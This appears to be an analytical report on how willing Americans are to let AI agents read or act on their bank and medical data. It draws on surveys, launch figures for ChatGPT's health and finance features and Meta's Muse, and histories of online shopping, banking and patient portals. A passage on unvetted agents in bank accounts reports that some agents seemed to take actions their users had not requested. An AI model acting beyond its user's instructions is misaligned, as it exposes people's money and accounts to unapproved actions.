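Small differences in the wording of a poll question may change the results considerably. Only about 15% of Consumer Reports' respondents were comfortable with an agent applying for a loan or credit card without approval "when it decides I might need more credit". A year later, 40% of FIS's respondents were comfortable with AI applying for one. The gap is more likely to exist because the agent decides to borrow in Consumer Reports' version than because opinion softened in between. Comfort with AI freezing suspicious charges was, if anything, slightly lower in the later survey.

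Poll results also depend on the answer choices. EY made people choose between an AI that acts alone and one that assists, so its 14% leaves out anyone who would accept both but prefers an assistant. Stripe's *The agentic shift* cites a finding by the consulting firm BCG that 42% of consumers would let an agent handle a purchase from start to finish. But BCG's figure includes anyone who would do so in at least one product category, even if only for printer ink.

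### Sponsors and samples

Most of the sponsors sell something that their findings help promote. Accenture advises companies on selling through AI agents, and Wright and colleagues tell those companies that consumers are ready for this but their systems aren't. TD, a bank, concludes that customers want "human-led, AI-enhanced" banking. SEON sells tools for telling helpful agents from harmful ones. Because these interests bias the results in different directions and by unknown amounts, averaging the surveys would not reliably remove the bias.

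Poll results are more persuasive when they run against the sponsor's interests. Accenture would benefit from evidence that people are ready for autonomous agents, yet it found only 9% willing to let an agent shop on its own and 12% willing to let one handle payment decisions. Similarly, Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, found majority support for banks using AI against fraud.

Some polls may also have sampled people who are unusually keen on AI. SEON found that 68% of US adults use an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task, but in Pew's June survey, only 51% said they ever use a chatbot. Either SEON reached many heavy users or its respondents counted almost any AI tool as an agent. In both cases, its figures on discomfort may not describe the public's view of software that can act.

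Even two surveys from one sponsor may not be comparable. Forkast describes a pair from Riskified, another fraud-prevention company. In late 2025, 70% of 5,400 people in several countries were at least somewhat comfortable with AI agents making purchases. One quarter later, 55% were not comfortable. If the surveys were comparable, comfort would have fallen by at least 25 points between them, far more than trust has moved in any of the repeated polls. A change in the sample or the question is a more likely explanation.

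### Age and the holder of the data

Willingness drops sharply after middle age, but the youngest adults are not the most willing.

| Generation | FIS: ready to hand over day-to-day money management | SEON: uncomfortable with an agent using their card | TD: interested in an AI banking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 58% | 47% | 59% |
| Millennials | 61% | 34% | 63% |
| Gen X | 33% | 52% | 45% |
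| Boomers and older | 11% (ages 62–69), 3% (70 and over) | 65% | 30% |

Millennials, who are roughly 30 to 45, were the most open in all three surveys. Their lead over Gen Z in the FIS and TD surveys is too small to mean much alone, but the 13-point gap in SEON's is probably real. The reason may be that people in their thirties have more bills to manage than people in their early twenties, though none of the surveys tested this.

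The gap between young and old may be smaller than the table suggests. All three companies polled online, and TD's respondents had signed up for a panel. Opt-in samples like this once made Holocaust denial look common among young Americans. Surveys with random samples show less difference between age groups. Consumer Reports found no notable demographic differences in comfort with AI in specific financial situations, such as fraud alerts and mortgage decisions, and KFF found similar concern about medical privacy in every age group. However, their questions differed from those in the table, and people of all ages can share a worry that stops only some of them from giving an agent access.

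A single survey also cannot separate the effects of age and generation. If today's millennials stay willing as they grow older, the public will become more willing as millennials replace their parents' generation, but only over decades. If people become more cautious as they age or as their savings grow, this replacement will raise overall willingness much less.

Americans trust banks more than AI tools, but the gap is smaller between shopping agents backed by banks and independent ones. Deloitte found that 79% of bank customers trust their bank's website for information on banking products, compared with 49% for generative AI tools. In TD's survey, 85% trusted their bank and 62% trusted AI as sources of information. In a Visa survey reported by Chain Store Age, 36% trusted a shopping agent backed by a bank and 28% trusted an independent one. A bank's backing therefore raises trust in a shopping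 agent by perhaps eight points, and most people still do not trust one with that backing.

Banks and payment companies have a stake in this comparison, because an outside agent that reads an account also gains data about the customer. In November 2026, Citi changed its online user agreement to caution customers against using third-party agents with its website and app, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). The warning may be good security advice, but it also helps Citi keep its customers. None of these surveys included a choice between a bank and an AI company with the same data, powers and refund policy, so the bank's advantage could come from its reputation, its legal protections or the fact that it already has the money.

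### What a forecaster can take from one survey

A single survey can show whether a forecast is possible by measuring how many people are willing. An earlier question was when one in ten US adults will let an agent make payments without approving each one. About 24% of Americans have already told Consumer Reports that they would be comfortable with an agent buying routine products this way, and 27% told Visa that they were comfortable with one spending without limits. Because both figures are above 10%, the date will depend less on how many people say yes than on what banks allow, what companies offer and how many willing people follow through.

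The bank-account question requires half of adults to say yes. The closest figures are SEON's 15% for sharing financial information with an agent and Consumer Reports' 35% for a chatbot with account access. Both are well below half, but neither is for an agent with read-only access. A poll on read-only access could give a higher or lower figure, and it could be done in a week.

TD reports that its 18% figure has changed little since an earlier survey, even though the share who trust AI "a great deal" as a source of information rose from 8% to 15%. Two surveys are weak evidence of a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that trust in AI's information will soon lead to trust in its independent judgment about money.

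People can expect AI agents to become a normal way to manage payments and still plan to avoid them. The payments company Aevi found that 51% of Americans would not feel comfortable with anyone using AI to manage their money, according to FF News. In the same survey of more than 3,000 adults, 44% expected AI agents to manage everyday payments within ten years.

A quarter of Consumer Reports' respondents said nothing would make them comfortable with agents making financial decisions, and 23% of SEON's said nothing would increase their trust. Most of these people were judging a product they had never used, and some may change their minds when a relative uses one without trouble, so adoption could eventually exceed 75%. It could also stay below that, because some people who now say they are comfortable may back out when an app asks for their bank password.

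## What people have let deployed agents do

In 2026, OpenAI and Meta began asking Americans to connect some of their most sensitive data to AI agents. ChatGPT can now read medical records and bank accounts, and Meta's agent, Muse, can read and send email and make purchases. More than 10 million people set up Muse in its first six weeks. But neither company has said how many people have connected a medical record or a bank account, so the large user numbers are only limited evidence of what data people let agents use.

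### Three products that ask for access

| Product | Release | Access level | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | Waitlist from January 2026, US users from July | Reads connected medical records and Apple Health data | OpenAI does not use connected data for training or advertising |
| Finances in ChatGPT | US Pro subscribers from May 2026, free users later | Reads connected bank and investment accounts | ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or move money |
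| Muse | United States from September 2026, then Canada | Reads or acts, as the user chooses | Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something |

OpenAI announced its health feature, then called ChatGPT Health, on January 7, but at first people could only join a waitlist, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026). HIPAA, the main US law on the privacy of medical records, does not cover consumer health apps, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026). Users therefore rely more on the company's promises than they would with a hospital.

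OpenAI strengthened one of those promises during the year. In January, it kept health conversations out of model training by default. On July 23, it began opening the health feature to all adult users in the United States. It now keeps connected records, and any conversation that uses them, out of training regardless of the user's settings (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

The bank connection first reached a much narrower group, ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $100 a month and could link accounts at more than 12,000 institutions, according to Quartz. In American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users*, Dylan Lerner, an analyst at the research firm Javelin Strategy, suggested that OpenAI may have started with its most expensive plan to sell subscriptions, limit the feature's reach or recover its costs. The first people to connect a bank account were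 probably far keener on ChatGPT than the average American.

Muse goes further than either feature because it can act. It can connect to email, calendars, health and shopping apps, payments and smart-home devices, according to NDTV's *Meta rolls out Muse but not everyone is sure about privacy*. Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, users decide whether the agent may only read their email or also send messages. When Muse buys something through Link, Stripe's payment service, Link creates a single-use card number, so Muse never receives the real one.

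A separate program, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and connected services. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Most purchases through Muse are therefore at the third access level, acting with approval.

### Asking, being offered, connecting and acting

Companies have mostly published the number of people who ask an AI about their health or money. They can also count how many people could connect an account, how many do, and how many let the agent act, and these four numbers can differ enormously.

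| | Health in ChatGPT | Finances in ChatGPT | Muse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the subject | Over 300 million a week | Over 200 million a month | Not published |
| Could connect an account | Not published | Not published | Not published, but over 10 million have set up an agent |
| Have connected an account | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Have let the agent act | Cannot change medical records | Cannot move money | A share of users, but no number |

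The 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week can't all be American adults, because there are only about 270 million American adults. But only people in the United States can connect their medical records. Dividing any future number of connections by 300 million would therefore make Americans look more reluctant to connect their records than they are.

Growth in the number of people asking ChatGPT about health doesn't show that more of them are willing to connect their records. That number rose from 230 million a week in January to over 300 million in July, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Only a limited group of testers could connect anything during those months, so nearly all of the growth came from people who typed a question or pasted in some data.

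In an April survey by Tebra of people who use ChatGPT for health, 34% had never uploaded any health information, 17% had uploaded bloodwork and 11% had uploaded prescriptions. EMARKETER, which describes the survey in *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, concludes that people may be slower to connect their health records than they were to ask general health questions.

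This matters for the forecast of when a quarter of US adults will have a medical record connected to an AI agent. Pew's June survey implies that roughly a third of adults ask chatbots about their health. If that share stayed the same and only those people connected records, about three-quarters of them would have to do so, more than four times the share who had uploaded bloodwork by April. Connecting a record once may be easier than uploading every new test result, so the share who connect records could be much higher. A smaller proportion would be enough if more people started asking chatbots about their health.

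OpenAI could publish the missing numbers, since it must know which accounts have a live connection. Even so, a single total for "people who use Health" would need careful interpretation, because it would combine people who have shared different kinds of data. Someone who connects only Apple Health may have shared just a step count, while someone who connects a hospital's patient portal may have shared years of diagnoses.

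### What Muse's 10 million users have done

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the figure of 10 million in a call with financial analysts on October 21. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) refers in its headline to people who "used" the agent, but its text and *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) refer to people in the United States and Canada who had set one up. Even if all 10 million were American adults, they would be less than 4% of that population.

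Far fewer people use Muse regularly. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. By the October call, according to Zuckerberg, a quarter of the people who had set up Muse used it daily, which would be about 2.5 million.

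Shopping is the most common use, but reports of the call differ on how many people shop. *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, a summary from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, puts the share at over a quarter of users. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, puts it at over a quarter of *engaged* users, without defining the term. About 2.5 million people have bought something through Muse if the quarter is of everyone who set it up, or closer to 600,000 if "engaged" means people who use it daily. Both numbers are below 1% of US adults.

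The average purchase was over $200, but a few large purchases could have raised it, since Muse also books travel. For example, nine purchases of $60 and one flight for $1,500 average $204, although nine of the ten buyers trusted the agent with only $60. The median, the middle purchase when all are ranked by price, would be more informative, but Zuckerberg did not give one.

Zuckerberg offered two other signs of strong demand. He said Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week because people bought more than either company expected. Osmonbekov notes that he did not say by how much, and expectations for a new kind of product may have been low. Zuckerberg also said that Plaid, which connects Muse to users' bank accounts, had never seen as much connector activity from any other service. Since Plaid also serves ChatGPT, this suggests that Muse's bank connection is busier than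 ChatGPT's. It does not show how many people have connected a bank, because a few million people who shop often could generate more activity than a larger number who check their balance once a month.

Zuckerberg was speaking to investors, and Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them make a sale, so he had a reason to choose figures that make the shopping look impressive. The figures Meta chose to give may well be accurate, but they don't include the number of people who tried Muse and stopped.

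None of this is much evidence about when one in ten US adults, or about 27 million people, will let an agent make payments they haven't individually approved. Muse's purchases do not count if the user confirmed each one, and Meta has not said whether anyone has authorized Muse to buy without confirmation.

### Unvetted agents in bank accounts

Some bank customers have given agents more access than their banks allow. CBS News' story about outside agents in customers' accounts drew on *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an October 22 report for Axios. Mills's mostly unnamed sources were bank and industry executives and other people familiar with the problem. Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks trying to contain the risk, and some banks knew of unauthorized access.

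In most of these cases, the customer had shared a password, so the access was unauthorized only because the bank had not agreed to it. In other cases, agents contacted banks' call centers or seemed to take actions the customer had not asked for. Executives were especially worried about customers who had also given an agent permission to buy things or move funds, and one official called the industry's concerns grave.

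Several banks restricted outside agents because of these concerns, and Morgan Stanley had begun to block them. A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, said customers should not give their passwords to anyone. Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms." That statement may be consistent with the report, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password and follows her instructions is unauthorized but arguably not rogue.

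Most banks still allowed read-only access, which budgeting apps such as Quicken already have, or were moving toward allowing it. Several executives accepted that customers will want to use agents and that banks must find a compromise. Meanwhile, some were planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access after a serious incident.

The report is good evidence that some early adopters will take large risks for convenience. Some of these customers may have wanted an agent to do things that no approved connection allowed, and others may not have known that a read-only connection would have been enough.

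Mills gives no number of customers or accounts, so this doesn't show how common the practice is among the public. If a bank with 50 million customers found agents in 50,000 accounts, that would be enough to alarm its executives, even though only one customer in a thousand would be involved. The share could also be far higher.

Even banks may not know how many of their customers use agents. Many cannot tell whether activity in an account follows a customer's instructions, and one executive told Mills that their bank struggles to tell one agent from another. An agent that behaves strangely is easier to notice than one that logs in, reads a balance and leaves. Banks could therefore be missing most of the customers who use agents quietly, and the cases they do find would make agents seem more erratic than they usually are. The number of agents could also fall simply because more banks block them.

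### Use compared with stated willingness

Far more people say they would let an agent buy something than have let Muse do so. In the Visa survey, 38% of US adults were comfortable with an agent completing a purchase, which would be about 100 million people. By late October, at most about 2.5 million people had bought something through Muse.

Despite the gap, the other 97 million may have been right about their own willingness. Muse was six weeks old, many Americans had probably never heard of it, and some of those who had were waiting for a reason to try it. The comparison also leaves out people who shop through other companies' agents. Forecasters can't assume that one in forty willing people will always follow through, since that ratio would have been zero the day before launch and will keep changing as the product spreads. For now, the number of people who shop with Muse is a minimum estimate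 of how many are willing to let some agent shop for them.

People can also use a company's products more than surveys of trust would suggest. Morning Consult found that net trust in Meta AI fell by at least five points over the year to April 2026. In August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a case with 48 states over social media's effects on teenagers' mental health, Veiga reports. Within weeks, millions of people gave a new Meta product their instructions and, in many cases, access to other accounts. They may have been the people who trusted Meta most, or people who disliked the company but wanted the product anyway. Meta's figures cannot separate these two groups, although they would probably respond very differently to a privacy scandal. Usage figures also would not reveal the privacy concerns that KFF found among people who share medical information with AI tools.

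The comparison is also weak because the survey and the usage data describe different people. A better study would ask several thousand adults in the same month whether they would connect a bank account, offer all of them the same connection, and record a few months later who had accepted. It would show how many people follow through, and how many connect an account after saying they never would. A company with a large user base could run such a study cheaply, but none of the published figures come from one.

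### Why people may use an agent they do not trust

According to Сизов, Zuckerberg said that people who connect their email and calendars to Muse are showing trust in its security. Trust is one possible explanation, but people's decisions to connect also depend on how easy it is, what alternatives they have, whether they understand the connection, and what the company set up in advance.

Convenience can raise use without changing anyone's opinion. In the first version of ChatGPT Health, people had to go to a separate section to get the full benefit. OpenAI found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, though a few heavy users could account for many of them. OpenAI therefore let users draw on their records in any conversation, which will probably make people use their records more often. Connecting a bank through Plaid also saves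 effort. Lerner told American Banker that without such a connection, a chatbot had to ask about every dollar of a person's finances before it could give tailored advice.

Other people may have no good alternative. Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, told reporters that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that many people lack timely care, Fierce Healthcare reports. She gave this as a reason ChatGPT is useful, but it is also a reason someone might use it without trusting it much. A man facing a six-week wait for a specialist may upload his scan results out of fear, then stop using ChatGPT when he finds a doctor he can call.

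People may also misunderstand what they have allowed, as some customers who share a bank password probably do. Approval requests are meant to prevent such mistakes, but Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving without thinking. Muse therefore asks only about more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones if the user has authorized them before. This probably makes each request more noticeable, but users may miss many of the agent's actions unless they later read the full record Meta provides.

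Default settings may matter most to anyone trying to measure a trend. When OpenAI opened its health feature in July, ChatGPT asked for permission before using connected health data, unless the user had chosen to always allow it. Since September, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, new health connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other services. The default for that setting is "Allow low-risk actions", which is looser than "Always ask" or "Allow read actions".

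If the share of ChatGPT users with looser permissions rises after September, the new default could explain all of the rise. A woman who connected her medical records in October and left the settings alone has given ChatGPT more freedom than one who did the same in August, but she may be no more trusting and may not know the setting exists. Muse also has a default that lets Meta use people's requests to its models unless they turn it off. The people who leave it on will include some who are happy to share, some who don't care and some who never looked at the setting.

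Protection against losses can have a similar effect. Link covers eligible purchases made through Muse against damage and loss and guarantees returns, so a shopper may be relying more on Stripe's refund policy than on Muse's judgment.

People who do not use these products may have reasons other than distrust. Apple Health connects only through an iPhone, some hospitals' records are not yet available, and most of the world cannot use Muse.

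Better evidence of trust would be people choosing to widen an agent's access while the default stays the same. If a Muse user first lets the agent read her email and three months later lets it send messages, convenience at sign-up cannot explain the second decision. Meta presumably has the data to count such people, as well as those who reduce access or disconnect. People's behavior after an agent makes a mistake would be even more informative, because by then they know something about the risk. If most of them kept their accounts connected when they could get the same help in other ways, that would be much stronger evidence of trust than 10 million new accounts.

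## How earlier services came to hold sensitive data

AI agents that read medical records and bank accounts are too new to show how people's habits change over a decade, but older services can. Americans now type card numbers into websites, bank online and look up test results on their phones, and pollsters followed each of these habits for years. Online shopping took about eight years to spread from a tenth of US adults to half, and online banking took about twelve. Pollsters asked about safety often enough to show a trend only for shopping, and those surveys suggest that people started buying online while they were still worried.

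### Paying by card online

Pew Research Center dates the first modern online purchases to 1994. Its report *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary* (1999) says that 1% of adults had bought online in 1995 and 13% by November 1998. *Online Shopping* (Horrigan, 2008) gives later figures of 35% in January 2002, 41% in February 2004 and 50% in August 2006. Pew's *Online Shopping and E-Commerce* (2016) reports that 79% of American adults had bought something online, up from 22% in June 2000.

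The share therefore passed 10% in about 1998 and reached 50% eight years later. The research firm Cyber Dialogue estimated that 9.3 million adults paid by card online in 1998 and that 19.2 million, or about one adult in ten, did so by the third quarter of 1999, according to Internet News' *Online Credit Card Transactions Doubles in a Year* (1999). By that estimate, the share reached about 10% in 1999 and took seven years to rise to 50%.

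Pew's series tracks online purchases rather than card payments, but in 2000 the two were almost the same. That summer, 46% of internet users had bought a product online and 48% had used a credit card to buy something online, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust and Privacy Online* (2000).

Much of the growth in online shopping came from more people getting internet access. Between June 2000 and September 2007, the share of adults who used the internet rose from 48% to 74%, while the share of internet users who had bought a product online rose from 46% to 66%. If internet users had been no more likely to buy in 2007 than in 2000, the share of all adults who had bought online would still have risen from 22% to 34%. It actually rose to 49%, so wider access alone explains nearly half of the increase.

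People who worried less about card security probably bought online first. In November 1998, 61% of internet users who had never bought online gave card security as a reason for not buying. Among those who had bought, only 17% had worried about it a lot, and 44% had not worried at all. In 2000, fewer than 3% of internet users said someone had stolen their card details online.

The best record of worry about card security online comes from the University of Southern California (USC), which surveyed more than 2,000 households almost every year. *The 2017 Digital Future Report* (Lebo, 2017) reports that 71% of internet users were very or extremely concerned about card security when buying online in 2001, compared with 45% in 2016. About a third of adults had already bought something online by August 2001, so online shopping spread while strong concern was still very common.

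Most of the fall in strong worry seems to have come by 2006, when 53% of adults were very or extremely concerned. Over the same five years, the share of adults who had bought online rose from 32% to 50%. But in every year of the survey, between 89% and 94% of cardholders had at least some concern.

There is a little evidence that worry eased earlier among the first web users. In 1996, a Georgia Tech survey found that web users thought online transactions were more secure than they had a year before. But hardly anyone had bought online by then, and most people who later did were not yet using the internet.

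Worry can also rise without reducing use. In 2007, after a series of large data breaches, the share of adults who were strongly concerned about privacy when buying online rose from 47% to 61%, according to Redmondmag's *Study* (2008). USC found that the share of internet users who shopped online rose from half to two-thirds over the same year. That increase may be partly noise, because Pew's figure for all adults barely changed (50% in 2006 and 49% in 2007), but neither survey showed a real fall.

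Jeffrey Cole, who directed the USC survey, attributed the result to convenience: "The advantages, the conveniences are so extraordinary." Shoppers also risked little from card fraud, since their liability was capped at $50.

Many people bought products online even though they disliked sharing the information required. In September 2007, 75% of internet users said they did not like giving out their card number or personal information online, yet 66% had bought a product online. At least 41% of internet users must have been in both groups, which is more than six in ten buyers.

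Horrigan estimated that 73% of internet users would have shopped online, instead of 66%, if everyone who disliked giving out these details had felt confident about it. The estimated gain was six points from giving dial-up users faster connections and three from persuading everyone that online shopping was convenient. These estimates come from comparing different people at one time, so they would overstate the effect of worry if some of the confident shoppers had become confident by shopping.

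Shoppers later let websites keep their card numbers. In a 2019 poll for the personal finance company Bankrate, 64% of Americans said they saved card numbers on websites or in apps. Only 8% thought this was very safe, and 44% thought it was somewhat safe, according to Larson (2019), in *Why You Shouldn’t Save Your Debit or Credit Card Numbers*. At least 12% had therefore saved a card number without saying it was safe.

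### Online and mobile banking

In 1994, before most people had heard of the internet, 9% of Americans who paid their household's bills used a computer or telephone to pay them or move money (Fox and Beier, *Online Banking 2006*, 2006). Internet banking spread more slowly than online shopping. Horrigan reports that 9% of adults had banked online in 2000, 18% in 2002, 27% in February 2005 and 39% in September 2007. The share was 46% in 2010 and 51% in 2013 (Fox, *51% of U.S. Adults Bank Online*, 2013). It therefore took about twelve years for the share to grow from 10% to 50%.

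Growth in online banking seemed to stop for about a year before resuming. Pew Research Center found that 44% of internet users banked online in November 2004, 41% in February 2005, 43% in December 2005 and 53% in September 2007. Some analysts had blamed the pause on a "trust gap" between people who were used to handling money online and people who were not, and predicted that banks would struggle to attract new customers.

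Horrigan attributes this jump to more banking services that were easier to use and to greater acceptance by customers, but he tested neither explanation. Faster connections may also have helped. In December 2005, 55% of home broadband users banked online, compared with 35% of dial-up users. By 2007, half of all adults had broadband. But broadband users also tended to be richer, and richer people were more likely to bank online.

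Mobile banking gives clearer evidence that people were waiting for a device. According to the Federal Reserve's *Consumers and Mobile Financial Services* (2016), the share of mobile phone owners with a bank account who used mobile banking rose from 22% in 2011 to 43% in 2015. Among those with smartphones, the share was 43% in 2011, 50% in 2012 and 53% in 2015. Most of the growth after 2012 therefore came from people switching from older phones to smartphones, rather than from smartphone owners changing their minds.

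In 2015, 28% of smartphone owners made mobile payments, about half the share who used mobile banking. As in the polls on AI agents, more people used the new tool to manage money than to spend it, but mobile payments also depended on shops accepting them.

None of these surveys repeated a question about the safety of online banking, so it is unknown whether worry about it fell before or after use rose. Worry was still common after mobile banking had spread. The Federal Reserve found that in 2015, 24% of mobile phone users thought people's personal information was somewhat unsafe in mobile banking, 18% thought it was very unsafe and 15% did not know. Three years later, about six in ten Americans expected new banking technology to put their privacy at much greater risk, according to the Center for the Digital Future's *Does digital technology in banking create more risks to privacy?* (2018).

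### Medical records

Some American hospitals began showing patients their records online around 2000, through websites called patient portals. The US government has tracked their use with the Health Information National Trends Survey, a survey of adults at randomly chosen addresses. *Individuals’ Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps, 2024* (Richwine, 2025) reports that the share of adults who had looked at their records online in the past year was 25% in 2014, 38% in 2020, 57% in 2022 and 65% in 2024. The share probably passed 50% in 2021. It passed 10% before the series began, so these figures don't show how long the whole rise took.

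Portal use grew until 2020 mainly because more hospitals, doctors and insurers offered portals. The share of adults who had been offered one rose from 42% in 2014 to 59% in 2020, while the share of those adults who used it rose only from about 60% to about 64%.

After 2020, people also became much more likely to accept an offer of access to their records. By 2024, 77% of adults had been offered access, and about 84% of those adults used it. If the acceptance rate had stayed at its 2020 level, only about half of adults would have looked at their records, rather than 65%.

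Several things changed at once. The 2020 survey ran from January to April, so it mostly shows how people behaved before the pandemic, according to ONC's *Individuals’ Access & Use Of Patient Portals & Smartphone Health Apps, 2020* (2021). The pandemic then probably increased demand for remote care. Also in 2020, the government published a rule that required health-record software makers to let patients access their records through an app of their choice. Among people offered access to a portal, the share whose provider had encouraged them to use it also rose, from 79% in 2020 to 89% in 2024.

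Encouragement from healthcare providers may have had a large effect. In 2024, 87% of people whose provider had encouraged them used their portal, compared with 57% of the rest. But providers may be more likely to encourage patients who have more results to look up, and these patients would use portals more anyway. The survey cannot separate the effects of the pandemic, the rule and providers' encouragement, because all three changed between the same two rounds of the survey.

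People also use portals for routine tasks. In a KFF poll, about three in four adults said they had used a health care app or website in the past year, most often to get test results, make appointments or manage prescriptions. Someone who signs in to book an appointment may see her records without having decided that online records are safe. Richwine gives no figures on worry, so the portal series cannot show whether it fell.

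Far fewer people have let a separate app gather their records. In 2024, 59% of adults had records in more than one portal, but only 7% used an app such as Apple Health Records to combine them. Lack of technology was not the main obstacle. That year, 81% of hospitals let patients access their records through apps and 84% let them send records to third parties, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*.

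Even the 7% may be too high. It is meant to cover all adults, but Richwine gives the same figure for people with several portals. If only those people used an app to combine their portals, the share of all adults would be about 4%. The reported growth, from 2% of adults in 2022, is also uncertain, because use among people with several portals rose only from 5% to 7%. Richwine says more research is needed to learn whether people don't want these apps or don't know about them.

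### Apps that read bank accounts

Mint, a budgeting app that launched in 2007, asked people for their bank usernames and passwords so it could collect their balances and transactions in one place. Plaid later made similar connections for many other companies' apps, and some banks now let customers connect an app without giving it their password. These services are the closest precedent for an AI agent that reads a bank account, but their history has the largest gaps.

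Those gaps would be hard to fill for the same reasons it is hard to count the people who have connected a medical record to an AI agent. For example, someone who linked her bank to a payment app through Plaid may remember the app but not Plaid.

### How long each service took

The table also includes Google Health, which let people store their medical records with Google. "Gap" means the surveys above give no usable figure.

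| Service | Launch | Share of US adults using it | Time from 10% to 50% | Views on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying online, mostly by card | 1994 | 1% (1995), 13% (1998), 22% (2000), 50% (2006), 79% (2016) | About 8 years | Very or extremely concerned about card security: 71% (2001), 53% (2006), 57% (2007), 45% (2016) |
| Online banking | Mid-1990s | 9% (2000), 18% (2002), 39% (2007), 51% (2013) | About 12 years | Gap |
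| Mobile banking | Gap | 22% (2011), 33% (2013), 43% (2015), all of phone owners with a bank account | Gap | Somewhat or very unsafe: 42% (2015) |
| Apps that read bank accounts | 2007 (Mint) | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Viewing medical records online | About 2000 | 25% (2014), 38% (2020), 57% (2022), 65% (2024) | Gap, but about 7 years from 25% to 50% | Gap |
| Google Health | 2008 | Gap | Closed in 2012 | Gap |

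The concern figures for 2001 and 2016 cover internet users, while those for 2006 and 2007 cover all adults. Most of the usage figures include anyone who has ever used the service, so one-time users count the same as daily users. The figures for medical records include only people who looked at their records in the past year.

To see how fast people's willingness changed, it helps to leave out those who had no way of using the service.

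| Service | Group | Share using it |
|---|---|---|
| Buying online | Internet users | 8% (1995), 32% (1998), 46% (2000), 66% (2007) |
| Online banking | Internet users | 13% (1998), 30% (2002), 53% (2007), 61% (2013) |
| Mobile banking | Smartphone owners with a bank account | 43% (2011), 53% (2015) |
| Viewing medical records online | People with an offer of access | 60% (2014), 84% (2024) |

Online shopping and banking grew fastest in their early years. The share of internet users who bought online rose by almost eight percentage points a year between 1995 and 2000, and the share who banked online rose by about four points a year between 1998 and 2002. After that, both rose by just under three points a year. Mobile banking among smartphone owners and portal use among people who were offered access each grew by about two and a half points a year.

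These rates may understate how quickly individuals, such as those already online in 2000, came to accept online banking. People who came online later tended to have lower incomes and less education than the first internet users, and each new group of cautious users held the average down.

### The services that stalled

All the services with long survey records succeeded, which makes them a biased sample. Google Health asked for data as sensitive as any of them did, but it lasted only about four years. When Google announced the closure in 2011, it said that some technically minded patients and fitness enthusiasts had adopted the service but the wider public had not.

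Distrust of Google may have contributed to Google Health's failure, but the service also took a lot of effort to use. Few hospitals could send records to it, so many users had to type in their own. By 2014, a quarter of adults were looking at their records through portals, where a hospital, doctor or insurer had already entered the data. Portals held the same kind of data for the same public, but they took less work and did not require patients to give their records to another company.

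Leaving out failures can badly distort a forecast. Suppose ten new services ask for people's bank data. Four reach half the public in ten years, and the other six close early. A forecaster who studied only those four would expect the next service to reach half the public in ten years, even though its chance of ever getting there might be only 40%.

Pollsters make the problem worse because they have little reason to keep asking about a service that few people use. The Federal Reserve's figures on mobile banking start at 22% and the government's figures on patient portals start at 25%, so both miss the slow early years of services that later succeeded. A service that never got beyond 5% might have no polling data at all. A fair reference class (past cases similar enough to serve as a starting point for a forecast) would have to include such services, even though their figures are hard to find.

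### How well the comparison fits AI agents

Mint and Plaid closely resemble ChatGPT's read-only finance feature. One important difference is that Mint's programmers decided in advance what it would do with a transaction, such as label it "groceries" and add it to a chart, whereas an AI agent chooses its own steps. If an agent can read a woman's bank account and also send email, she has to rely on it not to put her salary in a message to her landlord.

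This also makes other people's experience less reassuring. A shop's checkout page runs the same code for every customer, so a million safe purchases are good evidence that the next one will be safe. An agent may handle two similar requests differently, so if a friend's agent has paid her bills correctly for a year, that is weaker evidence about what yours will do. The history of earlier services is therefore a better guide to how soon people will let agents read their data than to how soon they will let agents pay without approval. Agents that wait for approval before paying fall somewhere in between, because the user still makes the final decision, as she does at an online checkout.

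AI agents have a clear advantage over the older services because most people already own the devices needed to use them. Online shopping could spread only as people got internet access, and mobile banking only as they bought smartphones. About half of US adults already use chatbots, so connected agents have many potential users.

These histories allow a rough estimate of when a quarter of US adults will have a medical record connected to an AI agent. If chatbot use stayed at about half of adults, half of all chatbot users would have to connect a record to reach a quarter. Online shopping reached half of internet users about seven years after its launch, and online banking took about twelve. ChatGPT's health feature opened to all adult users in the United States in 2026, so the same pace would give a date between about 2033 and 2038.

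That range assumes that connected records will succeed as online shopping and banking did. Apps that combine medical records are a closer match, and they had reached at most 7% of adults by 2024, twelve years after Google Health closed. An agent that explains a diagnosis may be far more useful than an app that only stores it. That is a good reason to expect faster growth, but the forecast should still account for how slowly the apps spread.

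The histories are also American, and worry keeps more people away in some countries than in others. In 2017, 25% of internet users in the European Union who had not bought online in the past year gave payment security or privacy as a reason, according to the OECD. The figure was nearly 70% in Portugal and Finland but under 10% in Estonia and Poland.

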